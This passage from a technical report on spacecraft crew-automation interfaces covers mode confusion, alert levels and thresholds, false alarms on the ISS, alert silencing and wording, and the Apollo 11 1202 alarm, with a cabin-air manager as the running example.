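The test assumes that operators read the display and remember what it means. In the simulator incident, the display changed a tenth of a second before the captain adjusted the rate of climb, so nobody could have read it in time. The same could happen if the cabin-air manager switches to the spare just as an astronaut reaches for Override. The manager could ask for confirmation if its label changed within the last few seconds.

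Rushby modelled forgetting by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about levelling off at any moment. He also added a light that showed whether the aircraft would level off. If the pilot checked the light before every action, the search found no action with a surprising result. This shows that the light provides enough information, but it assumes that the pilot looks. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not cover overloaded attention or difficulty recalling the right mental model.

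Rushby cites research by Javaux and Polson suggesting that operators unconsciously drop rarely used details from their mental models, and he proposes checking a simplified model as well as the one in the manual. With the cabin-air manager, a crew that has had a healthy main unit for months may remember only that Override leads to Manual. Checking that model against the machine reveals the error state again, even with the label split. If the hardware allows it, the better repair is therefore to redesign the spare so that Override always leads to Manual.

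A crew of four adds another difficulty because each astronaut may have a different belief about the current mode. Rushby suggests extending the method to several operators, each with a separate model.

### When the machine is too large

A system with 30 components that can each be on or off has more than a billion possible states, and quantities such as pressure add many more. Designers therefore have to leave details out of their models. Rushby argues that for mode confusion, they can keep the changes between modes and drop most of what happens within each mode. His model of the simulator incident needed to track only whether the aircraft was near its target. It had between 7 and 14 states, far fewer than the tens of millions that search programs routinely handle.

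If a simplified model allows events that could never happen, the search may raise false alarms, but it will not miss this type of fault. If the model leaves out a real transition, the search can miss the fault that transition causes. Rushby says he does not know whether his model of the simulator incident matches the real autopilot. Engineers can therefore check on the equipment any error state the search finds, but a clean result applies only to the model.

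A fuller analysis has to include more than the machine and the display. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, use separate models for the mission, the operator's task, the interface, the device's automation and the device's surroundings. This can reveal faults that arise only in certain circumstances, but each added model increases the number of combinations to check.

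In *Formal Verification of a Space System’s User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues applied model checking to the interface of a real space system. Their model, built from the system's operations manual, covered how operators move between displays, what each display contains and how the displays relate. A manual is a practical starting point, but it can imply behaviour that the machine does not have, as the 1989 autopilot shows, so a programme should also compare the model with the software.

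*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation, which can supply some of the detail that a small model omits. Model checking covers every case in a simpler model. Simulation can represent continuous quantities and timing, but it covers only the cases that are run. For the cabin-air manager, model checking could find the error state after Override, and simulation could then show how fast carbon dioxide would rise in each compartment. Crew trials would still be needed to find out whether people notice the problem.

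### When a component has learned its behaviour

Some components have no small state model to check. Suppose a neural network diagnoses the removal unit from hours of sensor data. Its diagnosis may depend on millions of numbers set during training, and two nearly identical sets of readings can lead to different diagnoses. Designers cannot reduce those numbers to a few labels that would let an astronaut predict the next diagnosis.

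Designers can limit what a diagnosis can change. If the network can only keep the main unit, switch to the spare or ask the crew, the mode logic around it is still a small state machine. The model checker can then test that logic with the network giving any of the three answers at any moment. If it finds no error states, a crew that reads the display and knows the rules can tell which mode the manager is in and what Override will do, even when the network is wrong. The crew still cannot predict when the network will switch to the spare.

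Engineers can also infer a state machine from a component's responses to test inputs. This might help the crew anticipate the network's choices, but the network's response to an untested input can contradict the state machine, and retraining can make it out of date. It is safer to require that a learned component change the system's mode only through a fixed list of outputs, and to apply the display test to the logic that handles them. This also works for a language-model assistant that triggers commands from such a list, but not for the assistant's free text, since its possible outputs can't be listed in advance.

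## When to alert the crew, and in what order

A display informs astronauts only if they are looking at it. If the main carbon dioxide removal unit fails while all four astronauts are asleep, they will miss the label AUTO–SPARE even if it appears on the screen at once. The spacecraft therefore also needs alerts, which are lights and sounds meant to draw the crew's attention to an event. A programme has to decide which events should trigger an alert and how strong the evidence must be before one goes off.

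### Five levels

NASA ranks alerts in five levels and gives each level a light and a sound (V2 10114). The last column of this table shows one way to assign events from the cabin-air example to these levels.

| Priority and level | NASA's test | Cabin-air event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergency, fire | A fire that threatens life and requires immediate action | Smoke comes from the removal unit |
| 2. Emergency, other than fire | Another listed event that threatens life and requires immediate action | Carbon dioxide reaches a level the programme lists as life-threatening |
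| 3. Warning | Requires immediate action because it could come to threaten life or the mission | Both removal units have stopped and little time is left |
| 4. Caution | Needs attention, but not immediate action | The main unit fails and the spare keeps the air within limits |
| 5. Advisory | A routine event, or an abnormal one too minor for a caution | The manager changes mode on schedule |

An emergency is an immediate threat to life, while a warning concerns something that could become one. NASA also describes an emergency as "specifically identified", so the programme must list its emergencies before flight. Uhlig, a flight director at the space station's European control centre, lists the station's emergencies as fire, a sudden drop in pressure, and toxic substances in the air. Such a list can change. Tobias and McMillan (2023) report in *Evolution of Hardware and Philosophy of Emergency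 Response Actions* that NASA raised the alarm for an ammonia leak to emergency level only in 2012, once it understood the danger better.

Whether an event is a warning or a caution depends on the word "immediate", which NASA does not define. Suppose both removal units have stopped, carbon dioxide will reach the programme's limit in an hour, and restarting the spare by hand takes 40 minutes. The crew must start within 20 minutes, so the event should be a warning. If the limit were five hours away, a caution would be enough. A programme could make the distinction testable by basing the alert level on the time left before the limit minus the time the work takes.

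The space station's rule for pressure loss shows that an event can require immediate action and still leave the crew hours. Chen, Walker and Williams (2025), in *Enhancing Future Commercial Space Stations*, give the border of a rapid depressurisation as a loss of 0.87 mmHg a minute. The crew then need to know the reserve time, which is the time until pressure falls to 490 mmHg, where critical equipment stops working and the risk of oxygen shortage increases. Because air escapes more slowly as the pressure drops, the formula contains a logarithm:

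reserve time = (P / r) × ln(P / 490)

P is the current pressure in mmHg and r is the rate of loss in mmHg a minute. At a pressure of 760 and a rate of 0.87, the reserve time is about 383 minutes, more than six hours. The event is still an emergency because the crew have to check their return vehicles, search many modules for the leak and keep enough time to retreat. The Orion capsule has about 2 per cent of the station's volume. Tobias and McMillan estimate that a loss of air that would take 6.5 hours on the station would take less than ten minutes in Orion. The same hole therefore calls for very different responses in the two vehicles.

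At the lower end of the scale, the classification depends on whether anyone has to act. If the main unit fails and the spare takes over, the air is safe, but the event is a caution because the crew have lost their backup and someone should repair it. NASA lets the crew silence the advisory tone for sleep but not the caution tone, so the alert will wake everyone even if the repair could wait until morning.

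If the spare also fails, the caution should become a warning. NASA's table classifies single events and does not require an alert to move up a level as the situation gets worse, so a programme needs to add that rule.

### Faults, failures and tolerances

NASA's human-rating standard requires the spacecraft to announce faults in critical systems, and it distinguishes faults from failures. A part fails when it cannot do its job within specified limits. A fault is any undesired state, including a software anomaly, or the immediate cause of a failure. A carbon dioxide removal unit that has lost a tenth of its capacity but still meets its specification has a fault, though it has not failed. The spacecraft must announce that fault because losing carbon dioxide removal could kill the crew.

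Read literally, the human-rating standard requires an announcement for every undesired state of every critical system. The five levels make this manageable, because the programme can announce a small fault as an advisory, without any sound.

Under another requirement, V2 10115, the system must notify operators when "selected system parameters are outside of tolerance". The requirement does not specify the parameters or the tolerances. NASA adds in the rationale that the system should explain the consequences if a person tries to set a value outside its safe range. An astronaut who raised the manager's switching level to 4 mmHg for a test would therefore get a warning at the time, but that warning would not help the next day if the astronaut had forgotten to change the value back.

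### Choosing the threshold

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, describes the choice of an alert threshold. Each time a system checks for a fault, it can alert when there is one (a hit), stay silent when there is one (a miss), alert when there is none (a false alarm), or correctly stay silent. If readings from healthy and faulty equipment overlap, no threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms.

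Suppose the manager checks once a day how much carbon dioxide the main unit removes. The unit has a fault on 1 day in 1,000. The check detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy days. In 100,000 days, the unit will have a fault on 100 days, and the manager will alert the crew on 99 of those. It will also alert the crew on 999 of the 99,900 healthy days. Of the 1,098 alerts, 99 are true, or about 9 per cent.

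The check is right 99 per cent of the time, but healthy days are so common that it produces more false alarms than there are faults. An alert is still informative. It raises the chance of a fault from 0.1 per cent to 9 per cent, so it would be sensible for the crew to look at the unit.

Engineers can make the check less sensitive. If readings from healthy and faulty units follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent lowers the detection rate to about 94 per cent.

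| Result over 100,000 days | Sensitive setting | Less sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faults detected | 99 | 94 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 6 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 9% | 48% |

The less sensitive setting produces about 900 fewer false alarms but misses about five more faults. The sensitive setting is therefore better if a miss does more than roughly 180 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is probably true for a fault that could kill the crew but not for a worn fan bearing.

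The same comparison gives a general rule. Let q be the chance of a fault given the reading, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Silence costs q × M on average, and an alert costs (1 − q) × F. The system should alert when silence would cost more, which happens when

q > F / (F + M)

If missing a fault is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should alert the crew as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds about 1 per cent. For a fault that occurs on 1 day in 1,000, a reading justifies an alert if it is about ten times as likely when the unit is faulty as when it is healthy. If the fault is ten times rarer, the reading has to be about 100 times as likely. A more serious fault would justify an alert on weaker evidence.

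Programmes rarely have the numbers this rule needs. Nobody can measure the frequency of a fault that has never happened, and comparing a death with a lost night's sleep takes judgement. The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although the hundredth may do more damage than the first if the crew have stopped believing the alerts. Writing the estimates down is still useful, because engineers and astronauts can then argue about the harms instead of an unexplained threshold.

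The number of false alarms depends on how often the system checks as well as how accurate each check is. The manager reads carbon dioxide every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per reading, the crew would hear about 173 false alarms a day. A common remedy is to wait for several bad readings in a row. Chen and colleagues report that the monitoring software for the station's American smoke detectors waits for three. If errors were independent, the same rule would reduce the manager's false alarms to about one every two months and delay a true alert by ten seconds.

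However, errors are often not independent. A cloud of dust can stay in front of a smoke detector for three readings, and a biased sensor gives the same wrong value every time. Adding a second sensor of a different type guards against such errors better than taking extra readings from the first.

An alert can also start and stop repeatedly when a reading hovers around the limit, as an alert set at 3 mmHg would if the reading went from 3.01 to 2.99 to 3.02. On its ISA Interchange blog, the International Society of Automation calls this a chattering alarm and says a common way to measure it is to count how many times the alarm repeats within a set interval, often 60 seconds. The manager could prevent chattering by starting the alert at 3 mmHg and ending it only when the reading falls below 2.8.

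### False alarms on the space station

According to Chen and colleagues, the station's automatic fire response went off at least 20 times in about six years, or about once every three or four months. Investigators later judged every alarm false. The usual causes were dust, erroneous sensor data and badly configured software.

After 20 false alarms, the next one may still be real. If 9 per cent of alarms were true, as in the worked example, 20 in a row would all be false about 15 per cent of the time. The count may also leave out some real events. In September 2021, Live Science's *Smoke sets off alarms on the International Space Station* reported that alarms sounded in the Russian module Zvezda and that the crew saw smoke and smelled burnt plastic. The Russian detectors have separate thresholds for smoke and fire, while the American ones have only a fire threshold, so the Zvezda alarm may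 not have been counted as a fire response. Chen and colleagues mention several smoke events over the station's history but no fires.

A false fire alarm frightens the crew and triggers an automatic response that stops the ventilation and cuts off the oxygen supply. A sudden shutdown can also damage an oxygen generator. F should include these harms, which grow with the number of actions that engineers attach to the alarm.

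Some false alarms on the International Space Station came at night. *False Alarm on ISS* (Cowing, 2004) quotes a NASA status report on fire and smoke alarms that went off shortly after one command computer took over from another. The crew found no smoke or smell and went back to bed. In April 2006, two astronauts were sleeping in the station's airlock when a software fault gave a false reading of low carbon dioxide. *Early Wake Up Call on ISS* (Cowing, 2006) quotes a Reuters report that loud alarms rang twice and NASA called off the overnight stay. Low carbon dioxide does not harm people, so such a reading is more useful as a sign of a bad sensor, and a quiet alert could have reported it.

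A nuisance alert is one that is false or calls for no action. In slides on alert design, NASA warns that too many alerts can become a nuisance and lead the crew not to respond, while too few can leave them unaware of a growing problem. ISA's blog describes industrial operators who acknowledge a chattering alarm with their backs to the console. This supports NASA's warning, but some alarms in those plants chatter more than 100,000 times a day. An astronaut on a six-month stay, by contrast, would hear perhaps two false fire alarms, and the 2004 crew checked for smoke before going back to bed.

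Whether a crew should check an alert before acting on it depends on how long the check takes and how long they can safely wait. If inspecting the removal unit takes two minutes and the air is safe for two hours, checking first is reasonable when only 9 per cent of alerts are true. If checking takes longer than the crew can safely wait, they have to treat the alert as true, however often earlier alerts have been false.

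### The ammonia alarm of January 2015

In the station's American segment, water circulating inside the cabin passes its heat to ammonia in pipes outside. The ammonia is at high pressure, so a break in the heat exchanger between the two loops could force it into the water loop and from there into the cabin. Tobias and McMillan rank this as the least likely of the emergencies that crews prepare for, and potentially the most severe. The station cannot remove enough ammonia from the air, so NASA could lose the whole American segment after a leak even if everyone survived.

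In the early hours of 14 January 2015, Houston time, an alarm indicated a toxic atmosphere and an ammonia leak in the Node 2 module's heat exchanger. NASA's *New Book Offers Inside Look at Station Flight Controllers* describes the response. Software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. The crew went to the Russian segment, which has no ammonia systems, closed the hatch and measured the air. They found no ammonia, and controllers in Houston did not see the other signs they expected from a real leak.

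*Alarm sends astronauts to shelter at space station (Update)*, a news report from the same day, adds that the six crew members wore emergency masks and had to take shelter twice. Scientific American (2015) reported that a rise in pressure in a water loop triggered the alarm. Boucher (2015) reported in *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015* that ground teams then traced the event to an incorrect reading from a computer in Node 2. They restarted the computer, and the readings returned to normal limits.

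The crew had to wait nine hours before they could return, according to the flight directors' account, or about eleven, according to The Moscow Times' *ISS Astronauts Leave Russian Segment After Ammonia Warning Proven False* (2015). They lost a day's planned work, and the response shut down a cooling loop and equipment in four modules.

That is a serious consequence for a false alarm, but a small one compared with six deaths or the loss of half a station. By the cost rule, the ammonia alarm should go off on slight evidence, so we should expect most of its alarms to be false. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues report that biased sensors or errors in routing data set off the ammonia response falsely on several occasions. NASA trains crews to assume that any unexpected toxic-atmosphere alarm means ammonia, so they put on masks first and diagnose the problem later.

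The sensitive alarm was workable because a team in Houston could spend the day checking it. The team compared several kinds of data and started a pump in the internal cooling loop before ruling out a leak. A crew near Mars would wait up to 44 minutes for the first answer from Earth, so the onboard system would have to do more of this checking itself and show, beside the alert, which independent readings support it and which do not. Otherwise, one faulty computer could keep the crew out of most of their spacecraft for far longer than a day.

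### Turning an alert off

When an alert keeps going off for no reason, the crew need a way to stop it. NASA's standard describes four ways, which differ in how much information the crew lose.

| Action | What stops | What continues | How the alert returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing (V2 10116) | The sound now playing | Everything else | NASA does not specify |
| Suppressing (V2 10177) | Sound and lights | Text message and log entry | The operator enables it again |
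| Shelving (no requirement of its own) | The alert, for a set period | NASA does not specify | Automatically |
| Inhibiting (V2 10155) | Monitoring, and with it the sound, lights and log entry | Nothing | The operator enables it by hand |

Suppressing is usually better than inhibiting for a carbon dioxide sensor that gives repeated false alarms. The crew can sleep, and the log still records each event, so engineers can see whether the fault follows the fan speed or the time of day. The log does not record inhibited alerts. NASA gives repeated false alarms as an example for both inhibiting, when a sensor problem causes them, and suppressing, when the cause is still under investigation. But the binding requirement on inhibiting covers only alerts that are out of service, and a programme should keep to that limit.

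The wording on suppression also has a gap. The binding sentence lets an operator suppress "audio and visual alert annunciations", and a text message is also visual. Only the rationale makes clear that the text should stay, so a contractor could remove the message too and claim to comply.

Shelving is the best protection against a crew forgetting that an alert is off, because the alert comes back on automatically. But the word "shelving" appears only in the rationales, which are not binding, so contractors are not required to provide it. V2 10154 requires only that operators be able to re-enable an alert, which doesn't help a crew that has forgotten it is off.

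Crews sometimes have reason to turn alerts off. Chen and colleagues report that smoke detectors on the station are inhibited during weekly cleaning, preparation for spacewalks and other dusty work. During these hours, the crew rely mainly on their own sight and smell to detect smoke. This is reasonable while people are awake and nearby, but it becomes dangerous if they finish cleaning and go to bed with the detectors still off.

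V2 10156 addresses this danger by requiring the system to audit inhibited alerts and report them to the operators. The rationale calls for periodic reminders so that operators can decide whether to keep each alert off. But the binding sentence sets no interval, so a single report at the start of the mission would arguably comply. The requirement also mentions only inhibited alerts. NASA treats shelving as a form of inhibition in one place and contrasts the two in another, so it is unclear whether the report must include shelved alerts. The report probably doesn't have to include suppressed ones.

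A sensible interval between reminders depends on how quickly the hidden danger grows. If carbon dioxide removal stopped overnight, a reminder each morning would come too late, while one every two hours would come in time but wake the crew. The manager could instead report all disabled alerts before each sleep period and require someone to confirm any that should stay off overnight. Smoke can become dangerous within minutes, so no reminder is frequent enough for smoke detectors, and shelving their alerts only for the length of the cleaning job is safer.

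An audit is also reliable only if the system's record of which alerts are off is accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a cargo vehicle that repeatedly sent false fire alarms to the station. Operators inhibited what they thought was the signal's main path, but the alarms continued because the signal also reached the command computer by another route. An audit would have listed the alarm as inhibited while it was still sounding. It would be worse if an audit listed an alert as active when it could not sound. Testing each alert from sensor to loudspeaker would reveal both errors.

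### When two alerts go off together

V2 10175 requires the system to rank alerts by level. According to the rationale, if several go off at once, the system keeps announcing the one with the highest priority until the crew acknowledge it. This prevents them from hearing a mixture of sirens and voices. NASA does not specify what happens to the other alerts in the meantime, or require them to sound afterwards. If a caution about the spare removal unit arrives during a fire alarm, a system could comply with the rule without ever sounding the caution.

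A programme can close this gap by adding one sentence that requires the display to list every active alert and the next alert to sound as soon as the crew acknowledge the previous one. The order would still not account for how much time the crew have to respond to each danger.

The delay can matter because the response to one alert may worsen the problem that another alert is about. Suppose a false fire alarm goes off just after both carbon dioxide removal units stop. If the example spacecraft responds as the station does, it turns off the fans. Carbon dioxide then collects around anyone who stays still, while the fire alarm delays the warning about it.

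*Astronauts Unfazed by False Alarms in Space*, a news report on a shuttle visit, describes a similar case involving two false alarms. One evening, a false depressurisation alarm startled the 12 people aboard the station. Shutting off the ventilation fans in response stirred up dust, which set off a fire alarm in another part of the station. Controllers established within about 45 minutes that no air was escaping. Under NASA's current ranking, fire comes before pressure loss, so if the leak had been real, the false fire alarm would have taken priority over the true pressure alarm.

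Chen and colleagues describe a false depressurisation with the same result, in which air rushing between the airlock and the rest of the station stirred up the dust. Engineers changed the software to inhibit the smoke detectors during a depressurisation response. The crew lose automatic fire detection for that time, but smoke might not reach the detectors anyway, because little air moves past them with the fans off.

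Ranking alerts by level doesn't help when they share a level. If a power line fails, the removal unit, a fan and two sensors may stop together and produce four warnings, none of which names the power line. *Upgrading the Space Shuttle Caution and Warning System*, a NASA report, describes this problem on the shuttle, where extraneous messages often cluttered the fault display and made diagnosis harder. For alerts of equal priority, NASA now suggests either a finer ranking within the level or a spoken message that several alerts are active, but neither method identifies where the crew should start.

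The manager could group the four warnings under the fault that would explain them all. A wrong grouping could hide a separate failure, such as a fan that broke in the same minute. The individual warnings should therefore stay visible under that fault, and any that remain after the crew restore power should sound again.

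## How alerts and status messages are worded

An astronaut may be asleep, or two modules away from the nearest screen, when an alert sounds. For the most serious alerts, NASA therefore fixes the sound, the order of the words and the pauses, and leaves the designer a few blanks to fill in. For text on a screen, it regulates colour and position closely but leaves most of the content to each programme.

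### Tone, phrase, pause

V2 10114 makes a table of alert sounds binding. In that table, NASA writes the spoken part of an alert as a pattern with slots for the condition and the location. The last column of this report's table fills in those slots for the example spacecraft.

| Level | Tone | Spoken pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, fire | Siren that rises and falls over five seconds | "Emergency", then "Fire" and the location, twice | "Emergency. Fire, Module B. Fire, Module B." |
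| Emergency, other than fire | Klaxon | "Emergency", then the condition and location, twice | "Emergency. Toxic atmosphere, Module B. Toxic atmosphere, Module B." |
| Warning | Two alternating pitches | "Warning", then a fault message and location, twice (both slots optional) | "Warning. Main bus fail, Module B. Main bus fail, Module B." |
| Caution | One-second tone, repeating | None | – |
| Advisory | Two short beeps, once (optional) | None | – |

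For emergencies and warnings, the system plays the tone, speaks the whole phrase twice, pauses, and repeats the sequence until someone stops it. Both slots in a warning are optional, so a system complies even if it plays the alternating tone and says only "Warning", which the crew already knew from the tone. A programme should make both slots mandatory.

The siren lasts five seconds, and a voice could say "fire" in less than one. One argument for playing the siren first is that it wakes people. NASA requires alarms meant to wake sleepers to be more than 15 decibels louder than the background noise, but this requirement (V2 10056) covers only non-speech sounds.

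A loud noise in a quiet cabin can also startle people so badly that they think less clearly. V2 10176 therefore requires the first sounding of an alarm to be 10 decibels below full level, which most people hear as about half as loud. NASA does not specify whether the first sounding is the tone alone or the tone with both spoken phrases. If it includes the speech, a heavy sleeper could wait more than ten seconds for full volume. Limiting the quiet part to the first tone would avoid that delay.

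The pauses give people time to think under stress. According to a note to the table, they last two to four seconds and are longer for less urgent alerts. But the entry for cautions specifies a one-second pause, so a contractor cannot follow both. The longer pause makes more sense, since a caution by definition does not need immediate action.

### One name, two cues

If a machine is "removal unit 2" in an alert, "scrubber B" in the repair procedure and "CO2 assembly, aft" on its casing, an astronaut who has just woken up has to work out that all three names mean the same machine, even though each is clear by itself. V2 10006 requires standard names throughout a system. NASA's rationale extends this to inventories, commands, procedures, displays and drawings, and to the people on the ground. A programme can check much of this by comparing lists.

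V2 10045 requires a second cue whenever colour conveys critical information, because people see colours differently under different lighting. Emergencies and warnings are both red, for example, but the emergency light flashes. When a reading crosses an alarm limit, the display must add an arrow pointing up or down, yellow for a caution and red for a warning. An astronaut who can't make out the colour can still tell from the arrow that carbon dioxide is too high, but not whether the alert is a caution or a warning. Adding a C or a W next to the arrow would show which it is.

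### Testing speech against tones

NASA's earlier alarm table specified a siren for fire, with no words. *Memo on Speech Alarms* (Sándor, Moses and colleagues, 2016) describes the studies that led the agency to allow speech. In one of them, 3 crew members and 11 other people rated six candidate sounds for each type of alarm, and both groups liked having spoken details after the tone. In 2010, people identified alarms faster when the alarms began with speech rather than a tone. The crew members, who already knew the tones well, noticed the difference but still preferred tones, alone or with speech.

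The software in the 2010 study had started the sounds after varying delays, so Sándor and colleagues repeated the comparison with fixed timing. Twenty-four people heard either a tone or a doubled word such as "Fire, fire", and clicked one of four icons. Some trials had no background noise, while others had recorded radio conversation or the sound of the space station's fans. Participants identified speech faster than tones, made an average of three fewer errors with it, and were less affected by noise. They answered wrongly in 276 of 6,912 trials. The difference in speed was about 300 milliseconds, according to a news report carried by AzVision, and a difference that small would rarely matter in a real emergency.

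The difference was much larger in a mock habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Six people worked on puzzles and computer tasks until an alarm interrupted them. They then had to record which alarm it was and fetch a code from elsewhere in the habitat. Five of them identified spoken alarms faster than tones, by an average of 4.8 seconds, and the sixth took about the same time for both. The group made no errors with spoken alarms and at most three with tones.

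That figure probably overstates the benefit for astronauts. In the laboratory, the researchers used icons so that hearing "fire" would not help people find the word "fire" on the screen, but the form in the habitat appears to have listed the alarm types in words. The participants had also learned the tones only shortly before the test.

For emergencies, NASA now requires a tone followed by speech, a combination that neither of these tests included. *Speech-Enhanced and Context Dependent Alerts* (Robertson, Holden and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 25 people whose ages and education resembled those of astronauts. Participants reconfigured a power system on a computer and reported each alert to a simulated mission control. The times below are for emergencies and warnings.

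| Measure | Tone only | Tone and speech |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge the alert | 5.40 s | 7.96 s |
| Further time to identify and report it | 3.77 s | 2.45 s |
| Total | 9.17 s | 10.41 s |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 95% |
| Participants who preferred it | 3 | 20 |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Speech made people slower overall because they listened to the message before pressing the button. Stanton and Baber, in *Comparing Verbal Media for Alarm Handling*, also found that people responded more slowly to spoken alarms than to text. But Robertson and colleagues' participants sat in front of a screen that listed the details, which gave the tone-only alerts an advantage. An astronaut repairing a pump in another module would have to travel to a screen to learn where the fire was. Hearing the location at once is worth a delay of about a second.

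Participants in the experiment also took 0.78 seconds longer to acknowledge cautions in sessions where other alerts included speech, even though they knew from training that cautions had no spoken message. Several said they had paused to wait for the words. The delay is harmless for a caution but matters more for warnings, because NASA lets designers name the fault in some warnings and omit it in others. The crew could then wait for details that never come, which is another reason to make both slots mandatory.

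Speech can also be hard to pick out among other voices. In the 2010 study, people took longer to identify alarms played over radio conversation. Sándor and colleagues suggest using a distinctive synthetic voice or playing the alarm in only one ear of the headset.

Another way to convey location is to give each vehicle its own tones. Robertson and colleagues had ten people use one set of tones for two connected vehicles, while nine others learned a separate set for each vehicle. People with separate sets classified alerts from their own vehicle about 0.6 seconds faster than the other group, with similar accuracy and workload. The groups were small and the two sets sounded very different, so the result does not show how many sets a crew could remember. For a crew that moves between several vehicles, a spoken location is safer.

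### What must appear on the screen

Cautions and advisories have no spoken phrase, so the crew depend on text to learn what they mean. NASA's rules for text are in Appendix F of the standard, and V2 10150 makes that appendix binding. The appendix uses "must" for requirements that the programme has to verify and "should" for goals that nobody formally checks.

The rules for status and error messages require a message to appear in a consistent, designated place but only recommend what it contains, although the content matters more. A message should give the crew what they need to understand the situation, decide or act, and an error message should include what is wrong, what caused it and what the crew can do. A contractor could therefore meet the binding rule with a message that reads only "Error 47", as long as it always appears in the designated place.

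NASA is stricter about the page that lists alerts. For each event, the page must show the priority, name, time, system and module, whether the event is still active, and the root cause "if available". Emergencies, warnings and cautions must link to the matching repair procedure. The page must also have a queue of unacknowledged events. A caution that arrives during a fire alarm would at least appear there, even if it never sounded.

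Appendix F requires displays for automated systems to show the current level of automation, such as automatic or manual. This partly fills the gap in V2 10161, which does not clearly require the current mode. But NASA's examples also include "full/partial/none", and a display that reads "partial" may not show the crew which mode the manager is in.

When someone tries to override or shut down an automated system, the display must describe the consequences before the system carries out the command. In the cabin-air manager example, the astronaut who pressed Override while the spare was running would have read that carbon dioxide removal was about to stop. That message would have prevented the mistake even with the ambiguous AUTO label. The label AUTO–SPARE is still better, because the crew can see it before they reach for the button, and they may start dismissing a message that appears every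 time.

Automated systems must also avoid "anthropomorphic phrasing", or wording that makes a machine sound like a person. "I'm worried about the air in Module B" clearly breaks this rule, while "Carbon dioxide rising, Module B" follows it. "The manager is waiting for the crew to open the valve" is harder to classify, but "Crew action required: open valve 2" gives the same information without the ambiguity. Before flight, reviewers can check every stored message this way, but not the sentences an assistant will compose itself.

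### Replies to commands

The crew also need to know what happened to their commands. NASA sets maximum response times in a table attached to V2 10022. A click, beep or light must confirm a button press within 0.1 seconds. If the command changes the state of equipment, the new state must appear within one second. If the work takes longer, the display must show within one second that it is in progress, then show the result within one second of completion.

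That result can be success, failure or unknown. "Unknown" is useful when an astronaut orders the spare removal unit to start while the airflow sensor is broken. Reporting success would be a guess, and reporting failure might send someone to repair a working machine.

NASA doesn't specify how long a command can stay "in progress" before the display must change to "unknown". The one-second limit starts only when a command completes, so if a valve never finishes opening, the display could show a moving progress symbol indefinitely. A programme can set a time limit for each command, such as 30 seconds for a valve that normally opens in 20.

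### Program alarm 1202

About five minutes into Apollo 11's landing burn in July 1969, the lunar module's guidance computer raised an alarm and displayed the number 1202. According to the annotated transcript in NASA's *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal*, Neil Armstrong reported a program alarm, gave the number and asked Houston for a reading on it. Twenty-seven seconds after his first report, mission control answered, "We're Go on that alarm." MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms Which Occurred* (1969) lists five alarms in under five minutes, four of them 1202 and one 1201.

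From the code, Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin could tell that the software had detected a problem and which numbered alarm it was, but not what had gone wrong, whether the computer could still guide the landing, or what they should do. Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, explains that a fault in the connection to the rendezvous radar was taking up about 13 per cent of the computer's time. The computer was overloaded, but its programmers had designed it to drop less important work and continue the essential calculations. The crew needed to know that those calculations were still running.

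Other people understood the 1202 code better. Eyles was listening at MIT, and Soulful Computing's *Error 1202* quotes him as saying that the word went round there, "Executive alarm, no core sets." Fred Martin, also of MIT, writes in the *Apollo 11 Lunar Surface Journal* that the alarms "really weren't meant for user recognition". Michael Collins, in orbit above the landing site, was looking up 1202 in his own checklist when Houston replied. Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11* quotes his account, which gives the checklist entry as "executive overflow".

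Houston could answer quickly because controllers had made a mistake in a simulation a few weeks before the flight, when they aborted a landing unnecessarily over a 1201 alarm. Afterwards, they studied every alarm code and wrote out a list by hand. During the real landing, the list was under the plexiglass on engineer Jack Garman's console, according to the NASA Office of Logic Design. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for the module's guidance, decided that the landing could continue. Aldrin later said that nobody had told him which alarms were safe and that he was "very much in the dark".

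An astronaut could not act on "executive overflow", even though it named the cause. The crew needed to know whether they could continue, and "Go" answered that without explaining the cause. Aldrin then worked out part of the remedy himself. He noticed that the alarm came up when he called for one particular display, and he later asked Houston for a time that the display would have shown.

Without a prompt answer, the crew would have had to choose between aborting and landing with a computer they had reason to doubt. Armstrong recalled that crews in simulations were ready to abort, while he and Aldrin were set on landing, so they might well have continued. But the controllers in the simulation had seen a similar code and chosen to abort, so the code number alone was not enough to settle the decision.

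About seven minutes passed between the first alarm and touchdown. If the same alarm had occurred during a landing on Mars, the crew would have waited at least six minutes for an answer from Earth, even with the two planets at their closest. The answer would have arrived about a minute before touchdown at best, and usually well after it.

Houston helped with the alarms, but Armstrong said in his debriefing that they had kept the crew's attention inside the cockpit, so he could not study the landing area until the module was below 2,000 feet. He then had to fly past a field of boulders. A more useful message would have been "Computer overloaded. Guidance running. Close extra displays." The module's computer could display only numbers and a few indicator lights, but a printed card beside it could have included those words.

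### Three messages for one fault

Suppose the main carbon dioxide removal unit in Module B is out for repair when air stops flowing through the spare, removal unit 2. Carbon dioxide is building up, and the manager can't determine whether a valve has jammed or a filter is blocked. As in the earlier example of a warning, the crew must begin restarting the spare by hand within 20 minutes.

The alert "Warning. Valve jammed, Module B." names a cause that nobody has confirmed. If the filter is the problem, an astronaut who spends 25 minutes taking the valve apart will start the real repair too late. The message still fits NASA's pattern, and the goal that error messages should state a cause encourages this wording. For the page that lists alerts, NASA asks for the root cause only if it is available. Programmes should apply that condition to all messages.

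The alert **"Warning. Carbon dioxide rising."** is true whatever the cause, and the manager can announce it at once. It also complies, because stating the location is optional. But four people in different compartments would not know where to go, and someone asleep in Module B would not know that the problem was in the air around them. As with the 1202 alarm, they would first have to find out what the alert meant for them.

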